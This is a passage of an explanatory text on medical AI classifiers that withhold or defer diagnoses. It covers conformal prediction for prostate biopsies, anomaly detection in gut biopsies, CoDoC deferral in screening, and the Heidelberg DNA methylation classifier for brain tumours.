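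Improving the order requires retraining. The revised Epic model suggests that retraining works, but every site had trained it locally, so Wong and colleagues can't separate the effect of local training from that of the new design. Retraining may need few examples if the network starts with suitable features. With ten labelled images per category, Kunwor and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 0.41 from a network pretrained on a wide range of skin disease, compared with 0.19 from the one trained on cancers.

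Retraining on local records can also teach a model local shortcuts, such as which department uses which X-ray machine. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing training cases so that the disease is equally common in each hospital or department would partly fix this. Recognising the source would then no longer help the model predict the disease, but many films would have to be left out.

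A model adjusted once may need adjusting again. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that the AUROC of a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year later than the first, but the two overlapped in time, so the passage of time may not be the only reason for the drop. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model every week and found no decline, but they followed it for less than six months.

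The number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor because nobody has to establish the patients' true diagnoses first. When the pandemic began, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A hospital can use this count to detect a change within days, but not to determine whether the extra alerts are correct.

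It is harder to check whether sepsis alerts are right once staff can see them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient can then count as a case of sepsis that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the revised model was introduced. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original model, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

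## Biopsy classifiers that can withhold a diagnosis

Chow's rule for abstaining works only if a classifier's confidence score is close to its true chance of being right. The two can easily differ, as they did in the pneumonia and sepsis models. Conformal prediction does not require the score to be a true probability. It compares each new case with past cases whose diagnoses are known and outputs every label that fits well enough, which may be one label, several or none.

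Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to an AI system that reads prostate needle biopsies. The system decides whether a biopsy contains cancer and, if it does, assigns one of five grades of aggressiveness. Its training slides came from a screening trial of Stockholm men aged 50 to 69.

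### How the method chooses its labels

The developers first set aside a calibration set of labelled biopsies that the network has not trained on. Each biopsy gets an oddness score (technically, a nonconformity score), which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the network gave a cancerous biopsy a 95% probability of cancer, the score is 0.05, and if it gave only 30%, the score is 0.70.

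The system then tests each label on a new biopsy. To test "cancer", it scores how odd the biopsy would be for a cancer and compares that score with those of the calibration cancers. If almost none of them are as odd, the system rules out "cancer".

Suppose a hospital has 19 benign biopsies and 19 cancers for calibration, and tolerates a 10% error rate. The classifier rules out a label if the new biopsy would be among the two oddest when grouped with the 19 calibration biopsies with that label, so the cut-off is the second-highest calibration score. The table shows the answers for two invented pairs of cut-offs. With the loose pair, the classifier keeps "cancer" if its probability is at least 30% and "benign" if its probability is at least 40%. With the strict pair, the minimums are 80% and 70%.

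| Network's probability of cancer | Loose cut-offs (0.70 and 0.60) | Strict cut-offs (0.20 and 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Benign | Benign |
| 45% | Benign or cancer | No label |
| 90% | Cancer | Cancer |

If the new biopsy is a cancer from the same source as the 19 calibration cancers, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order of oddness. Its chance of being in the top two is 2/20, or 10%, so the true label stays in the answer at least 90% of the time. Writing ε for the tolerated error rate, the guarantee is:

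P(true label is in the answer) ≥ 1 − ε

This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the answers will be less informative. It assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. That assumption is reasonable when a hospital calibrates the system on its own patients and they keep arriving in no particular order.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 19 cases per label, about one hospital in 12 would get a cut-off that keeps the true label less than 80% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) shows this problem on images of nine types of colon tissue, where 19% of small calibration sets gave results far below the promised level.

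### One error in 794 biopsies

Olsson and colleagues trained the network on 6,951 biopsies and calibrated it on another 837. They set separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer so that the guarantee would hold for each at their chosen confidence level of 99.9%. They tested the system on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, and on 179 biopsies of unusual tissue.

| Test | Errors without the method | Errors with it | Biopsies given both labels |
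|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Unusual tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

Ten of the 14 errors in the first row were missed cancers. The method prevented 13 errors by sending 175 biopsies to a pathologist, or about 13 referrals for each error prevented.

A calibration set of 837 biopsies is too small for the 99.9% setting. It contained 366 cancers, so by the ranking argument a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance (0.27%) of being odder than all of them. A true error rate of 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration cancers. The single error in the test was one missed cancer out of 354, about the rate to expect from a calibration set of this size.

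An answer of "benign or cancer" can't be wrong, so a system that always gave it would never make an error. If a hospital acts on the single-label answers and refers the rest, the answers it acts on can therefore be wrong more often than the system's guarantee suggests. A 95% guarantee permits five errors in 100 patients. If the system gives both labels to 40 of them, any errors must fall among the other 60, and five errors there would be a rate of about 8%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, advise against using conformal prediction to pick out the more accurate answers, partly for this reason, and find that it has limited practical value when there are few classes.

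With two labels, the method amounts to two cut-offs on the probability of cancer. It helps a hospital choose those cut-offs, but a biopsy that the network misclassifies with high confidence will still get a single wrong label.

Conformal prediction is more useful for grading, where pathologists often disagree. At a confidence level of 67%, the system gave only the correct grade for 49% of cancers and several grades for 20%. It was wrong for 28%, compared with 33% without conformal prediction. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, its answers included 65% of the specialists' individual grades. When it gave several grades, it typically gave two, which is more informative for a doctor than a single grade that many specialists would dispute.

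### When the guarantee lapses

The guaranteed limit on the error rate did not hold when the scanner changed. Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two machines, trained the network on images from one and tested it on images from the other. The error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every setting. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other laboratories, in Stockholm and in Stavanger, Norway.

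A hospital can use the same mathematics to detect the change, because the system's outputs should have the same distribution in old and new cases if the cases are exchangeable. Olsson and colleagues needed about 49 slides to detect the new scanner and 10 to 12 to detect the other laboratories, far fewer than a hospital needs to measure sensitivity. But a different mix of patients could also change the distribution of outputs. In Stavanger, 71% of the biopsies were benign, compared with 56% in the calibration set.

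The unusual tissue consisted of 108 benign biopsies that can look like cancer and 71 biopsies of rare forms of prostate cancer. The system gave a single label to only 36 of these 179 biopsies, and three of those labels were wrong. That is one wrong answer in 12, compared with one in 619 on the ordinary biopsies. Across all the unusual biopsies, the error rate was 1.7%, about 17 times the tolerated 0.1%. The system labeled none of the benign biopsies as only benign, giving 106 of them both labels, benign and cancer, and calling the other two cancer.

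Sending 80% of such biopsies to a pathologist is still a good result. But the system did this because the network gave most of them middling probabilities, and nothing guarantees that unfamiliar tissue will get a middling probability.

These biopsies were also atypical examples of listed conditions, since each was either benign or cancer. The guarantee cannot hold for an unlisted condition, because the system only tries labels on its list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, measured the effect with a classifier for the two main types of that cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. When half the patients had cancers from other organs, the classifier's answer included the true label only 47.8% of the time, against a target of 95%. That is almost exactly the 47.5% expected if the classifier met its target for the lung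 cancers and missed all the others.

### What an empty answer means

When a patient's condition is not on the classifier's list, the best answer it can give is no label. Olsson and colleagues describe such an empty answer as a typical sign that a case is very different from the training data, but their system gave no empty answers on the 179 unusual biopsies.

The table of cut-offs shows why. When the probabilities of two labels sum to 100%, loose cut-offs leave a range in which both labels pass, and strict ones leave a range in which neither does and the answer is empty, but no single pair of cut-offs can leave both ranges. A confidence level of 99.9% makes the cut-offs very loose, so an empty answer was practically impossible, however unusual the tissue.

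The empty answers came instead in the grading test, on ordinary cancers from the home laboratory, with ten at a confidence level of 67% and seven at 80%. Such an answer mostly means that the network rated no grade likely enough, which can happen when a familiar cancer falls between two grades.

The classifier would give a better warning of an unlisted condition if its oddness score measured how far a biopsy lies from past examples of each label. Tissue far from both benign and cancerous examples would then fail the tests for both labels. Conformal prediction allows any such score, but the method would then have the weaknesses of distance scores, which did worse than plain confidence on skin photographs.

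### Screening slides before classifying them

Zhang and colleagues built TRUECAM, which puts a separate detector in front of the classifier. They changed the network so that dissimilar slides stay far apart in its internal features. They also discarded the small image tiles that did not help distinguish the two lung cancers. This removed two thirds of the training tiles. Slides that pass the detector go on to conformal prediction.

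The detector had an AUROC of 0.949 for separating lung cancers from 698 slides of other cancers, compared with 0.876 for the unmodified network. But to catch 99% of the other cancers, it also had to reject 39% of the lung cancers. TRUECAM therefore lets some slides of other cancers through and compensates by giving both labels more often. This kept the share of answers containing the true label close to 95% over a wide range of patient mixes. To set the compensation correctly, a hospital would need to know roughly how many slides of other cancers get past the detector.

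Zhang and colleagues also report the error rate among single-label answers, the figure a doctor would want. At a 99% guarantee it was 1.9%, down from about one in eight without conformal prediction. The journal version appeared in June 2026. It added slides from a Hong Kong hospital and tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers, according to Technology Networks' *New Framework Renders AI Trustworthy for Cancer Subtyping*.

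A pathologist usually knows from the request form which organ a slide came from, so rare diseases of the same organ are a more useful test. Kahya and colleagues, whose detector compares slides with a disease's name and one example, ran such a test on brain tumours, treating seven rare types as listed and 118 others as unlisted. All the slides came from one collection, unlike those in their test on rare lung cancers.

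The detector's AUROC was 92.6% on whole slides but only 74.9% on small patches, possibly because patches leave out the surrounding tissue. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the listed tumours, the whole-slide version also accepted 28% of the unlisted ones. Using ten example slides per disease instead of one raised the AUROC by only about one point.

### Learning what common tissue looks like

All these systems start from a classifier and add a way to withhold its answer. An anomaly detector instead learns what common tissue looks like and flags everything else, without naming a disease.

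Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, built an anomaly detector for stomach and colon biopsies. Ten common findings account for about 90% of these biopsies, and the remaining 10% included 56 different diseases. The common findings include healthy tissue and mild disease, such as chronic inflammation of the stomach and harmless polyps in the colon. The main dataset, from the Charité hospital in Berlin, had 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 of rare ones, half from each organ. They trained the detector without any of the rare slides.

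Training still required something to contrast with common tissue, so Dippel and colleagues used 2,901 slides from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. They trained one network to distinguish small patches of common stomach tissue from patches of everything else, and a second to do the same for the colon. Each slide's score is the average over the 10% of its patches that look least like common tissue, so a small tumour can raise the score even if the rest of the slide is normal.

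The choice of contrasting images made a large difference. This table gives the AUROC for rare findings in a single training run with each type of image.

| Images used as "everything else" | Stomach | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Cancer slides from a public archive | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| Other organs, same hospital | 93.5% | 88.5% |
| Other organs plus the other half of the gut | 94.4% | 91.5% |

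A network trained to distinguish biopsies from photographs of dogs learns almost nothing about tissue because the task is so easy. Slides from the same hospital share stains and a scanner, so the network has to distinguish them by the tissue itself.

Over the full experiment, the AUROC was 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. For cancers alone, it was 97.7% and 96.9%. Allerton (2024) reports these last two figures as accuracy in *AI Versus GI Disease*. Without retraining, on slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, the AUROC was 94.5% for the stomach but fell to 85.9% for the colon.

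The detector did less well on false alarms. The next table shows the share of common biopsies that it flagged at three settings. The last column leaves out two colon conditions that the detector failed to recognise.

| Rare findings caught | Stomach | Colon | Colon without the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27% | 62% | 15% |
| 99% | 48% | 95% | 51% |
| 100% | 64% | 96% | 78% |

Among 1,000 stomach biopsies, 100 of them with rare findings, the 95% setting would flag 95 rare findings and about 244 common ones. That could be useful for deciding which slides a pathologist reads first. For the colon, the same setting would wrongly flag about 556 common findings, so the pathologist would save much less time.

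The two omitted conditions are a harmless brown discolouration and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection visible as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface of the colon. Dippel and colleagues point out that pathologists usually need special stains to see the infection, so leaving it out is fair when comparing the detector with a pathologist. But they left it out after the detector had failed on these slides, and hospitals should expect an anomaly detector to miss unlisted diseases that barely change the tissue.

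Dippel and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that a system could already handle up to a third of common biopsies automatically without risking a missed rare disease. The claim relies on the 100% setting, which they found by looking at the rare slides in the test. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the next rare stomach slide would have about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all 100 rare stomach slides in the test. This estimate assumes that the new slide comes from the same mix of diseases, but many of the rare diseases appeared on only one slide. For the colon, the 100% setting cleared only 4% of common biopsies, or 22% without the two difficult conditions.

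The detector flags slides without identifying the abnormality, so a pathologist has to work out whether a flagged slide shows lymphoma or a parasitic worm. A general "abnormal" output for chest X-rays has the same limitation.

### Deciding whether the doctor would do better

Abstaining helps only if the clinician who takes over is more likely to be right. None of these systems checks that, but learned deferral does. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that Google researchers developed for screening programmes and published in a journal in 2023.

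CoDoC is a small second model added to an existing classifier. It learns from past cases, using the classifier's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each. From these it estimates how often the classifier and the clinician are right at each level of the score. For example, if the classifier was right 60% of the time on mammograms scoring around 0.5, and radiologists were right 80% of the time, CoDoC would send a new mammogram with that score to a radiologist. If the classifier was right 99% of the time at scores near 0.02, and radiologists 97%, CoDoC would accept the classifier's answer.

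The full method weighs sensitivity against specificity instead of counting all errors equally. It also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, because a hospital may have only a few dozen cancer cases to learn from. The smoothing helped on a small American dataset but made almost no difference on larger ones.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in a British screening programme where two radiologists normally read each case. CoDoC matched the programme's cancer detection with 25% fewer false alarms and about a third as many readings. They also tested it with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three.

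For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether any rule based only on the score could have helped. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges in which to defer, and deliberately gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases. Even then, deferring gained almost nothing, because the radiologists were not more reliable than the classifier in any particular score range. A hospital can run the same check before paying radiologists to read deferred cases.

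CoDoC can miss the same unlisted conditions as the classifier because it never receives the image. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) shows that CoDoC typically accepts the classifier's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers cases in between to a radiologist. If an unlisted condition gets such a high or low score, no radiologist reviews the case.

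Suppose 10,000 mammograms score close to zero, and five of them show a rare tumour that the classifier does not recognise. A rule that uses only the score has to treat all 10,000 alike. Sending them all to radiologists would restore most of their workload and many false alarms, so CoDoC accepts the classifier's answer. This is best on average, but the five women with tumours get a negative result that a radiologist might have corrected.

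Because CoDoC ignores the image, a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings. The hospital could keep most of that advantage while running a separate anomaly detector on the images and sending any flagged case to a radiologist, whatever its score.

Retuning CoDoC on local patients would not remove the blind spot. The classifier became less accurate on mammograms from a new American population, but CoDoC outperformed both the classifier and the radiologists after tuning on as few as 40 local cases. Forty cases are enough to show that middling scores have become less reliable, but they will almost never include a tumour that occurs once in several thousand mammograms.

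## A brain tumour classifier that can report no match

Neuropathologists use a classifier that often gives no diagnosis. Researchers in Heidelberg built it to identify tumours of the brain and spinal cord from their DNA, and it reports "no match" when no class scores high enough. Users worldwide had put more than 160,000 samples through its website by October 2024, according to *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, by Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues. The classifier was at first for research only, but a spin-off company has offered it as a diagnostic tool since 2022, according to the health industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW.

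Pathologists often disagree about which of roughly 100 types of brain tumour they are looking at, and the type matters because some tumours need only surgery while others barely respond to any treatment. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018) write in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* that traditional pathology also puts doctors under pressure to assign every tumour, even an atypical one, to a described type. Their classifier reads DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. A tumour's pattern reflects the kind of cell it grew from and the changes that came with the cancer.

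### Votes from 10,000 trees

The first published version, v11, was trained on 2,801 reference samples in 91 classes, each with at least eight samples. Of these classes, 82 were tumours and nine were control tissue, such as healthy or inflamed brain. Capper and colleagues had also seen signs of several rarer tumour classes but had too few cases to include them, so they knew from the start that the list was incomplete.

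A laboratory extracts DNA from the tumour and uses a chip called a methylation array to measure methylation at hundreds of thousands of sites. The classifier uses the 10,000 most informative sites. It is a random forest, a collection of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree compares methylation at a series of sites with a threshold for each, then votes for one class.

The share of votes is a poor guide to certainty because it varies between classes. A typical member of one class might get 80% of the votes, while a typical member of another gets only 40%. A second model corrects for this by learning from the reference samples how patterns of votes relate to the true classes. For each sample, it uses only votes from trees that were not trained on that sample. It then applies softmax to weighted sums of the vote shares to produce 91 calibrated scores. Like any softmax output, these scores are calculated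 on the assumption that the sample belongs to one of the listed classes.

Closely related classes can split the probability between them, so the classifier also adds up the scores within each of eight families of classes. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain cancer in adults. This tumour's best class score is only 0.60, but five related glioblastoma classes score 0.20, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The family total is 0.93, which is enough to report a glioblastoma.

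### A cut-off based on 32 mistakes

To choose a cut-off, Capper and colleagues repeatedly trained the classifier on two thirds of the reference samples and tested it on the rest. It got 1.14% of the samples wrong, or about 32 of the 2,801, when confusion between classes in the same family was counted as correct. The team then looked for a score that would separate these mistakes from the correct answers.

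| Cut-off | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.958 | 82.7% | 100% |

They chose a threshold of 0.9, roughly midway, partly because everyday samples scored a little lower than the carefully selected reference samples. Many centres use 0.84 instead. Under Chow's rule, 0.9 suits a hospital that considers a wrong class ten times as bad as no match, and 0.84 suits one that considers it about six times as bad.

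All 32 mistakes involved samples whose true class was on the list, so the developers set the cut-off without any data on unlisted tumours. An unlisted tumour gets "no match" only if the trees happen to assign it to different classes. The method doesn't guarantee that they will, but it is more likely here than in a classifier with two or three labels, because telling 91 classes apart requires information about a wide range of tissue.

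### The first 1,104 tumours

Capper and colleagues next ran the classifier alongside ordinary diagnosis on 1,155 new tumours. The material from 51 was unsuitable, mostly because it contained too few tumour cells. Of the remaining 1,104, the classifier matched 977 (88%) to a class and reported no match for 127.

The match agreed with the pathologists' diagnosis in 838 cases and disagreed in 139. In 171 of the 838, it also supplied a subgroup that the microscope could not show. Pathologists re-examined the 139 disputed tumours with further genetic tests and changed the diagnosis to the classifier's in 129, or 12% of all the tumours profiled. This changed the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, in 92 cases, raising it in 53 and lowering it in 39. Five outside centres also changed 12% of their diagnoses, 50 out of 401.

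These revisions are good evidence that the classifier finds pathologists' mistakes, since the extra genetic tests did not depend on its answer. They are weaker evidence of how often the classifier itself is wrong, because nobody re-examined the 838 tumours on which it agreed with the pathologists, and for some of the newer classes there is no other test to check it against.

Patient outcomes are a more independent check. Sill and colleagues describe a German study of more than 1,200 children with newly diagnosed brain tumours. Some had tumours that looked high-grade under the microscope but were low-grade by methylation. Over a median follow-up of two and a half years, these children did better than expected for a high-grade diagnosis, so the classifier could spare some of them unnecessarily intensive treatment.

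### Fewer matches elsewhere

Most other centres have matched a smaller share of their tumours:

| Setting | Tumours | Cut-off | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 1,104 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Hamburg | 1,481 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Netherlands and Scandinavia | 502 | 0.9 | 66% |
| Netherlands and Scandinavia | 502 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Consultations, United States | 1,045 | 0.84 | 66% |
| Referrals, London | 325 | 0.84 | 55% |

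The Hamburg figures come from *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* (Drexler, Brembach and colleagues, 2024). The Dutch and Scandinavian figures come from *Brain tumour diagnostics using a DNA methylation-based classifier* (Priesterbach-Ackley, Boldt and colleagues, 2020), where the match agreed with the original diagnosis in 54.4% of all tumours and led to a new diagnosis in 9.8%. The American series is from *Impact of the methylation classifier and ancillary methods on CNS tumor diagnostics* (Wu, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2021).

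Referral patterns explain part of the spread. The London hospital mostly ordered the test when histology was unclear or other results conflicted, and the American centre received tumours that had been hard to diagnose elsewhere. The classifier matched half of the 289 tumours that arrived with only a description such as "glioma". Hamburg, where the test was part of the routine workup, had a much higher match rate. But referral cannot explain all of the spread, because Heidelberg's series also included many rare and difficult cases and still had the highest rate.

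Tumour purity, the share of the sample that is actually tumour, probably matters too. Suppose that a site carries the methyl tag on 90% of the DNA from a certain tumour but on only 10% of the DNA from normal brain. If just 40% of the sample is tumour, the array measures:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%

Normal cells in a sample dilute the tumour's methylation signal, so a decision tree that tests whether methylation at a site exceeds 50% can give the wrong result. If this happens at enough sites, the trees' votes scatter or move towards a control class. Heidelberg aimed for samples with at least 70% tumour cells, while the Dutch and Scandinavian centres analysed samples of highly variable purity.

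Wu and colleagues found a strong association between tumour purity and the classifier's score. Drexler and colleagues found lower purity, by one of two measures, in their least classifiable tumours. Priesterbach-Ackley and colleagues saw no clear effect, but they relied on estimates of tumour cell percentage, which they call notoriously imprecise.

If a laboratory knows the purity and the normal pattern, it can reverse the calculation: (42% − 0.6 × 10%) ÷ 0.4 = 90%. As a proof of concept, Wu and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on suspected glioblastomas that the classifier had matched to control or inflamed tissue, and recovered glioblastoma-like profiles.

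The classifier may also have performed better on Heidelberg's own samples, since much of the reference set came from there. When Wu and colleagues mapped their own samples together with the reference samples, some tumours of the same type did not overlap, most likely because of technical differences between laboratories.

The match rate also depends on how specific an answer the hospital wants. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, the classifier matched 79% of 75 children's tumours to a broad group at the 0.9 cut-off, but only 59% to a specific subclass. A tumour can therefore be confidently matched to a broad group but get "no match" at the subclass level.

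### What doctors do with no match

The classifier can report no match even when the tumour's type is on its list. Glioblastoma was on the list, but 79 of the suspected glioblastomas in the American series scored too low for a match, and other evidence confirmed glioblastoma in 56 of them.

A low-scoring result may still help. In the Dutch and Scandinavian series, 60 tumours scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The suggested class supported the original diagnosis in 34 of these and would have been misleading in 12 (20%), about the error rate expected from a calibrated score of 0.8. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the suggested class would have been misleading in 22 of 70 cases.

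The Heidelberg guide usually accepts a score down to 0.84 if no other evidence strongly contradicts it, and generally discards one below 0.5. For scores in between, it suggests looking for more evidence, for example by sequencing a gene that is often mutated in the suggested class. Wu and colleagues used such methods to reach a diagnosis for 146 of 351 low-scoring tumours (41.6%), but 166 of the 351 patients received only a descriptive diagnosis.

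In the Dutch and Scandinavian centres, the methylation result took up to two weeks, so a doctor who waited for it before ordering other tests could lose that time if the report read "no match". In Hamburg, Drexler and colleagues found that 69 of 1,481 tumours scored below 0.3. The hospital's tumour board took a median of 17 days after surgery to recommend treatment for patients with these tumours, compared with 9 days for patients whose tumours scored between 0.3 and 0.84.

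Both of those groups fell below the cut-off, so the eight extra days are not the difference between a match and no match. A fairer comparison is available for glioblastoma:

| Score | Start of further treatment | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 38.5 days | 12 months |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | 28 days | 18 months |
| 0.84 or above | 29 days | 16 months |

Patients in the middle group started treatment as quickly as those with a match, so a score below the cut-off need not delay treatment if the doctors have a likely diagnosis. Only patients with the lowest scores started later, by about ten days.

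The shorter survival is harder to interpret. The delay probably accounts for little of the difference, since Drexler and colleagues cite evidence that survival may suffer if treatment starts more than eight weeks after surgery, and the delayed group started after five and a half weeks. The lowest score range also contained only 22 patients, some of whom may have had a different disease. Five had tumours that had returned after radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and the chromosome changes typical of glioblastoma were less common in this group. Even so, it is sensible to plan treatment early, as Drexler and colleagues advise, when the surgical findings and histology point to glioblastoma, because waiting for a match benefits these patients little.

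### Confident matches that were wrong

The classifier can also be wrong when it matches a tumour with high confidence. Of the 333 tumours that scored at least 0.9 in the Dutch and Scandinavian series, pathologists rejected the match in five. Later evidence favoured the classifier in three of those, so the pathologist's diagnosis isn't always the right standard.

More worryingly, the classifier matched another five samples in that series to control tissue, although pathologists could see tumour cells in all of them. Three had an estimated tumour content of 60% to 80%, so low purity is not an obvious explanation. A doctor who relied on the score alone might conclude that the surgeon had missed the tumour, or that there was none.

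The Heidelberg guide describes a mistake that comes from the closed-world assumption. Fibrous tissue that grows as a reaction near a tumour sometimes scores above 0.9 for a rare tumour of infancy, desmoplastic infantile astrocytoma or ganglioglioma. The tumour also contains a lot of fibrous tissue, and the classifier apparently has no class that suits the reactive tissue better. The guide therefore disregards a high score for this class unless the patient is an infant with a tumour in one of the cerebral hemispheres. This check relies on the patient's age and the tumour's location, neither of which the classifier uses.

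Sometimes nobody can tell whether a match is wrong. Priesterbach-Ackley and colleagues describe a 15-year-old girl with a tumour near the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. Under the microscope it looked like a pineoblastoma, but the classifier gave a score of 0.99 to a type of medulloblastoma, a tumour that normally grows at the back of the brain. Genetic tests found the mutation and the chromosome loss typical of that medulloblastoma. The doctors kept the diagnosis of pineoblastoma because of the tumour's location, and noted its unusual genetics. Patients with the two diagnoses may have different outlooks, and a higher score would not have settled which diagnosis applied.

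### Turning rejected tumours into new classes

The Heidelberg group kept the unmatched profiles that users agreed to share and searched them for tumours that resembled one another. Most systems in the earlier sections do nothing more with a case after rejecting it.

Researchers used t-SNE and UMAP, which map samples so that those with similar methylation lie close together, without using diagnoses. If several unmatched tumours form a cluster away from every known class, they may share an undescribed disease. Researchers then check whether the tumours also have genetic changes, microscopic features or a clinical course in common. If so, they can add the group to the reference set as a new class and retrain the classifier.

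Capper and colleagues found such a pair among their 127 unmatched tumours. The two tumours came from girls, looked alike under the microscope, and had many extra copies of the same short stretch of chromosome 6, a change found in none of the other tumours. That stretch contained five genes, including PLAGL1. The 2025 version of the classifier includes a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of genes from the PLAG family, so the two girls probably had that disease.

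Wu and colleagues saw the same process partway through. Several of their patients had an aggressive spinal tumour, ependymoma with extra copies of the MYCN gene, which had just been described and was not yet on the classifier's list. These tumours formed a separate group in an empty area of the map. The new version of the classifier lists them, and the World Health Organization (WHO) now recognises them as a tumour type.

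That version, v12.8, has 7,495 reference samples, about 11% of them from users' uploads, and 184 subclasses, including control tissue. The earlier version had 91 classes, but many of the additions are subdivisions rather than new diseases. One group of childhood ependymomas, for example, now has nine subclasses. The classifier adds up scores at three higher levels so that these fine divisions don't make every answer uncertain, and Sill and colleagues recommend applying the 0.9 cut-off at the family level.

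Each class also has an evidence grade from a to d. Level a means the class is identical to a type in the WHO's 2021 classification, and level d means it is supported only by a cluster in a map. A score of 0.95 for a level d class is good evidence that the tumour resembles others in the cluster, but it tells a doctor little about how to treat the tumour.

In cross-validation, v12.8 identified the right subclass 95% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.028. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, so 0 is perfect and confident mistakes raise the score most. A label given a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Every sample in this test belonged to one of the 184 subclasses, so neither figure measures how the classifier handles a tumour that is not on the list.

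Sill and colleagues also compared the two versions on 97,213 tumours, chosen because the new version, v12.8, had scored them at 0.7 or more. This selection guaranteed that v12.8 would do at least as well as the old version, which scored 82% of the tumours at 0.7 or more and left 17,464 unclassified. The new version assigned at least 4,137 of those to glioblastoma and astrocytoma classes of kinds the old list already covered, so for these patients the improvement came from more training examples rather than a longer list.

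The classifier did less well on the Hamburg patients. When Drexler and colleagues reran their 69 lowest-scoring tumours on v12.8, about two thirds received a suggested class, but only six scored 0.84 or higher. Rerunning the same tumour on a different version can still change its result, which is why *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH-Mutant Gliomas* recommends that reports state the classifier's version.

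### How many tumour types are still missing?

Sill and colleagues argue that the discovery of new classes has plateaued. They estimate that collecting ten cases of a typical rare subclass takes 2.9 years on average, at 1,236 tumours a month. After nearly a decade of uploads, they think it unlikely that many clearly distinct types remain undiscovered, though they don't rule it out.

By the paper's figures, such a subclass makes up about one in 4,300 tumours. A disease ten times rarer would take 29 years to produce ten cases. The estimate is also based on rare subclasses that researchers have already found, which were presumably easier to find. The uploads include few patients from low- and middle-income countries, as the paper acknowledges, so a tumour more common there could easily be missing.

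### Algorithms that look for new categories

The Heidelberg group inspected its maps by eye, a step other researchers are trying to automate. In novel class discovery, an algorithm learns from labelled images of known categories and then sorts a second, unlabelled collection into new ones. It assumes that the second collection contains only new categories, which is never true of a hospital's patients. Generalized category discovery allows the second collection to contain both known and new categories.

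In *MedXplore*, He, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply the generalized version to medical images. They build on SimGCD, a method that gives the network one output for each known category and extra, unnamed outputs for new ones. The network learns the known categories from labelled images. For each unlabelled image, it processes two altered copies, and its prediction for the first becomes the training target for the second. The network gradually assigns images that look alike to the same output.

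The main danger is that a classifier will give new diseases familiar labels. MedXplore is designed to prevent this by focusing the network on small areas that differ from their surroundings and by requiring a wider separation between categories that are easy to confuse. On a set of images from inside the gut, it reduced the rate at which new categories were mistaken for old ones from 14.5% to 0.8%.

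That is a large improvement, but the method assumes that the number of categories is known in advance. Nobody knew in 2018 how many kinds of brain tumour were missing from the list, and that is still true. SimGCD also rewards the network for using all its outputs about equally on average, to stop it from putting everything into a few categories. This suits medicine poorly, because one disease may be thousands of times rarer than another.

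Even if the algorithm sorted similar images perfectly into numbered groups, someone would still have to find out whether the patients in a group have the same disease or were only imaged on the same scanner. The algorithm also needs several examples to form a group. For the first patient with an undescribed tumour, the best available result is still "no match", and a pathologist has to keep looking for the diagnosis.

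## Eye-screening devices that test for one disease

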